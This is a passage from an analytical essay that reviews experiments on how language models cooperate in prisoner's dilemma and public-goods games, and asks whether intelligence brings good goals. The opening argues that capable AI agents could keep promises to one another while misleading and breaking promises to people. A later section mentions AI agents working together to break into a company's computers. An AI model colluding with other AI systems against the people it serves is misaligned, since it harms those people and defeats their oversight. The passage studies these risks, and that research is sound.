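We can estimate how accurately the weaker player must predict the agent's choice for the agent to do better by cooperating. Suppose he predicts correctly with probability a and then makes the same choice he expects from the agent. With the ordinary Warwick payoffs, the agent gets 48a + 12(1 − a) on average by cooperating and 25a + 50(1 − a) by defecting, so it should cooperate if a is at least 0.62. The threshold rises to 0.82 for the agent that can seize resources and to about 0.99 for the nearly self-sufficient agent.

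Gauthier's constrained maximisers only have to judge somewhat better than chance whether the other will cooperate when the stakes are roughly equal. A person dealing with a nearly self-sufficient machine would have to judge this correctly 99 times out of 100, even though the machine would be much more capable than her and might be trying to mislead her. Another machine of the same kind that could inspect its code might find this much easier. Powerful agents could therefore have good reasons to keep their promises to one another while breaking their promises to us.

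## Capability and cooperation in AI models

Nobody can yet test an agent far more capable than people, but researchers have tested many of today's large language models in dilemma games. These models learn from huge amounts of text, and their developers then train them further in how to respond to people. People in the human studies have similar brains and drives, whereas each developer trains its models in its own way. We can therefore compare models of similar ability from different developers, and models of different ability from the same developer. If intelligence by itself made agents care about others, more capable models should cooperate more regardless of who trained them, even when cooperating doesn't benefit them.

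### Similar skill, different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Before each move, a model read the rules and the results of earlier rounds. The moves had neutral labels such as J and F. The standard prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the one-shot experiment at the London School of Economics, but it lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this.

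The models scored fairly similarly on coordination (0.62 to 0.85) and on strategic depth (0.54 to 0.90), which covers games such as one where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cooperation rates cover ten games, four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

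If the skill scores are accurate, differences in skill can't explain the differences in cooperation. But the scores may be too coarse to show whether abler models cooperate more, because nearly all the models score about equally well. Affonso found no detectable difference in strategic skill between the cheapest and most expensive models, which differ a great deal at other kinds of work.

Changes within each developer's range tell us more:

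| Models, oldest first | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "mini" models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI, "nano" models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 53.7%, 23.0%, 48.4% |
| Google, "Flash" models: Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Google, "Pro" models: Gemini 3, 3.1 | 56.2%, 35.7% |

Newer models are generally more capable, so as capability rose, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models and increased among Google's Flash models. The larger models from both companies show no steady trend.

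Anthropic's models provide the best evidence here for the values reading. Two versions of the small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 69 to 72 per cent for the four larger models. However, the small models in the study played both one another and simple programs such as tit for tat, while the larger ones played only the programs.

Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after a partner had cooperated and 5.1 per cent after a partner had defected. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 92.8 and 4.5 per cent. Haiku's partners had cooperated about half the time, and Opus's about 72 per cent of the time. If Haiku had responded in the same way to partners who cooperated as often as Opus's did, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time after the opening round instead of 37, closing almost half of the gap between the two models. This estimate probably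 overstates the effect of the partners, because some of Opus's partners cooperated only because Opus had cooperated with them.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability, but supports this only with each developer's average and range. The published rates imply that the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in cooperation among the 25 models. Separating the nine larger models from the other sixteen accounts for about 36 per cent, with two categories instead of seven. Three of the seven developers also have only one model each, so their averages automatically match those models' rates. The developer probably matters a good deal, but these data don't show that it matters more than size.

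### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models have had extra training in working through a problem before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether these models cooperate better than others. Seven copies of a model played a 15-round game. In each round, every copy got 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a common pot. The researchers then multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the copies.

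In a group of seven, a player who contributes a token gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23. The player therefore loses 0.77 and the other six gain 1.37 between them, so contributing is worthwhile only if w, the weight the player puts on their tokens relative to its own, is above about 0.56. The models could also choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, which can give even a selfish player a reason to contribute.

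| Model | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 |
| o3-mini (reasoning), low, medium and high effort | 9.3, 11.1, 12.6 |

All the reasoning models contributed less than all four ordinary ones, including two not shown here. In its explanations, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Yet payoffs in its groups averaged 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 40 they would have been if no one had ever contributed, while payoffs in Llama's groups averaged 46.8.

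Llama may have contributed to earn rewards rather than because it cared more about the others. It joined the group with rewards and punishments over 99 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for o1-mini, and one of its explanations mentions that a large contribution might attract rewards. Reasoning itself probably doesn't reduce cooperation either, because o3-mini contributed more as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, although they ran the high setting only once.

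Models that can run with or without extended reasoning allow a cleaner comparison. In Affonso's data, Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with extended reasoning and 39.8 per cent without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 26.5 and 28.5 per cent. Reasoning raised both models' strategic depth scores, so they got better at thinking through games but cooperated about as much as before. We would expect this if a model's willingness to cooperate is largely separate from its ability.

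Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, studied a different kind of ability: access to a longer record of past moves. Seven models, told to aim for long-term reward, played four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Giving them more history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds, but 21 per cent when it could see 80.

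In a long record, a single defection stays visible for many rounds and can provoke retaliation, which adds more defections. When Liu and colleagues replaced most of an 80-round record with invented cooperation, the models cooperated much more, so the length of the record wasn't the main problem. Models often cooperated less when they wrote out their reasoning. In the game with the largest effect, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first.

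The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in the common-pot game the examples came from, and from 35 to 100 per cent in a trust game it hadn't trained on. Its scores in maths, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same or improved slightly. Almost all of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead, but in either case the training changed its cooperation much more than its general ability.

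The training may have made Mistral-7B better at pursuing the goal in its instructions without changing its final goal, which would fit the means reading. All these models had instructions to earn as much as possible over the long run, and cooperation is a good way to do that when another round is 99 per cent likely.

### What models do in the last round

A selfish player should defect in the last round of a match of known length, just as in a one-shot game. If both players in a ten-round match know this, a threat to defect in round ten can't deter defection in round nine, since both will defect in round ten anyway. The same argument applies to round eight and so on back to the first round. People rarely follow this reasoning all the way back, but Affonso cites research showing that their cooperation usually falls to between 10 and 20 per cent in the last round.

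| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro played as the means reading would predict for a capable selfish player. It cooperated while its partner could still retaliate and stopped as soon as that was no longer possible. In its written reasoning, it referred to trust and reputation through round nine, then wrote about defecting.

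Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did not change their behavior. Their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, and Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a final goal for these models. He adds that his design can't rule out the possibility that they are not inclined to apply the backward argument to cooperation.

Opus 4.6 may still have been repaying cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection in round ten, when it cooperated 57 per cent of the time. That rate would result if about 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round nine and it responded to their moves as it did over the match as a whole. The 57 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that it was slightly more likely than not to cooperate with any given partner.

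A fixed concern for partners wouldn't produce that pattern. The payoffs were the same as in the LSE game, so here too, anyone who cares enough to cooperate with a partner who will cooperate should also cooperate with one who will defect. Either an attachment to fairness or a habit of copying the partner's last move could explain the pattern.

Even if Opus 4.6 values fairness for its own sake, that wouldn't show that its intelligence produced the value. Gemini 3 Pro was also an advanced model, and it never cooperated in the last round. If the two models have different values, the most likely explanation is that their developers trained them differently.

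### Cooperation that ignores the payoffs

Both readings assume that players respond to the consequences of their choices, for themselves or for others. Several models seem to do this surprisingly little. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models that kept the same partner with people and models whose partners changed. People cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent with changing partners, which makes sense because cooperation is less likely to benefit a player whose partner won't be there to return it. Most of the models stayed highly cooperative in both conditions or cooperated more with changing partners.

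Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed a sharper test in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put 120 into a shared pool, with each player contributing 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the pool falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so the group should aim for the target only when p is above one half.

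When p = 0, there is no catastrophe to prevent, and nobody gets the units in the pool. Contributing then costs the player something and helps no one, so neither selfishness nor concern for others can explain it. Yet four of the five models contributed anyway:

| Average contribution at zero risk | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
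| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The neutral wording, which removed words such as "disaster" and the statement that the group "must" reach its target, made little difference. Telling each model that only its own final payoff mattered had a large effect on three of the four models that had been contributing. Even then, Haiku and Flash-Lite each contributed about 20 units when the risk was just 10 per cent. They kept about 20, but would have averaged 36 by contributing nothing. An extremely risk-averse player might choose this, but would still have no reason to contribute at zero risk.

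When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls which of two plans would earn more on average, three of the models (Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna) usually answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed almost the same. The researchers call this kind of steady contribution a default, and they warn against treating a cooperative choice as evidence of a stable preference for cooperation.

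These are among the newest models tested in a dilemma game, but they weren't the strongest available. The researchers chose them as the kind of model that companies might deploy in large numbers. More capable models have also come out since the ones Affonso tested. A stronger model might be better at using its information about the payoffs to choose its moves, which would make its choices more informative about its goals.

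### Prompts, textbooks and points

Rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its ability. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, note that prompt instructions heavily influence how a model plays, and they tried several versions before picking the most consistent one. Some models are more sensitive to wording than others. Two rewordings of the collective-risk game hardly changed the contributions of four of the models, but one of the rewordings cut Grok 4.20's from 35 units to 21. Affonso planned to vary the framing and the stated goals but didn't do so at scale, so we don't know how well his rankings would hold if these changed.

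The models' training text very likely also includes explanations of the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat and why a rational player defects in the last round. Singh and colleagues even named the game in their prompt. Neutral labels make the game harder to recognise, but 5, 3, 1 and 0 are standard textbook payoffs. A model that defects in round ten could be applying what it learned about last rounds instead of calculating what benefits it.

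Qwen3-235B seems to do something like this in the collective-risk game. It usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, even when its group needed those last 2 units. At 90 per cent risk, withholding them is a very bad choice for a selfish player. If the others contribute their share, contributing leaves the model with 20 units for certain, while withholding leaves it with 22 units and a 90 per cent chance of losing them all, worth 2.2 on average. So a model's last-round choice doesn't reliably show whether it is being kind or shrewdly selfish.

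The models also had nothing at stake. Economists pay their participants so that points will matter to them, but a model can't use its points after the game. If the points don't matter to it, it gives up nothing by cooperating, and its generosity is weak evidence of what it would do with money, computing power or anything else it could use. For the same reason, GPT-5 Nano's constant defection doesn't show that it is greedy.

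The most serious problem is that developers train models to respond in ways people approve of. A model may cooperate and write about fairness because training rewarded such responses, just as Armstrong's clerk filled in forms because he was held at gunpoint. We couldn't have learned what the clerk wanted by watching him. Training also affects a model's written reasoning, so that reasoning can't show why the model cooperates either. To learn more, we would have to see what a model does when cooperating conflicts with something else its training has rewarded.

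### Cooperating against an outsider

Dilemma games include only the players' payoffs, but cooperation can hurt people who aren't playing. AI agents that worked together to break into a company's computers, for example, would be cooperating with one another while harming an outsider.

Two shops that agree to keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, since each could gain by undercutting the other, but their customers pay more. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude like this without being instructed to. So even a model that always cooperated with its partners in the last round might care about nobody else, which is another reason not to treat a high cooperation rate as a measure of good goals.

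### Intelligence or training?

On the values reading, intelligence may still make models more cooperative, even if OpenAI's training had a stronger opposite effect on its small models. The higher cooperation of Anthropic's larger models fits this explanation. But if ordinary changes in training can take a line of models from 50 per cent cooperation to 6 per cent, the effect of intelligence is too weak to rely on. Such a weak effect is compatible with the tendency version of the thesis, which denies only that greater intelligence makes good goals likely by itself.

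Any link between size and cooperation might also come from the human writing that models learn from, which contains a great deal about fairness, promises and revenge. Affonso suggests that larger models may have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in that writing. If so, greater ability would help a model pick up values already in its training text, much as it may help a person learn the norms of her society. A machine that learned from something else might not show the same link. AI models are therefore a less independent check on the human evidence than they first appear.

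The support for the possibility version of the thesis is modest but more direct. Three models largely stopped making pointless contributions after a single instruction to care only about their own payoff, though their ability hadn't changed. One could object that their real goal was to follow instructions and that the selfish goal was only a means to it. Even so, the result shows how easily the same ability can serve different ends.

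What models are likely to be like also depends on which ones people keep using. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy whichever model earns more. Within any one group, the player who contributes least always does best, because everyone faces the same risk. In a population of six agents, this process favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the models it played with. At 90 per cent risk, the favoured mix of models reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random. In larger populations, where agents played in many different groups, the same process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, a model that nearly always contributed exactly its fair share.
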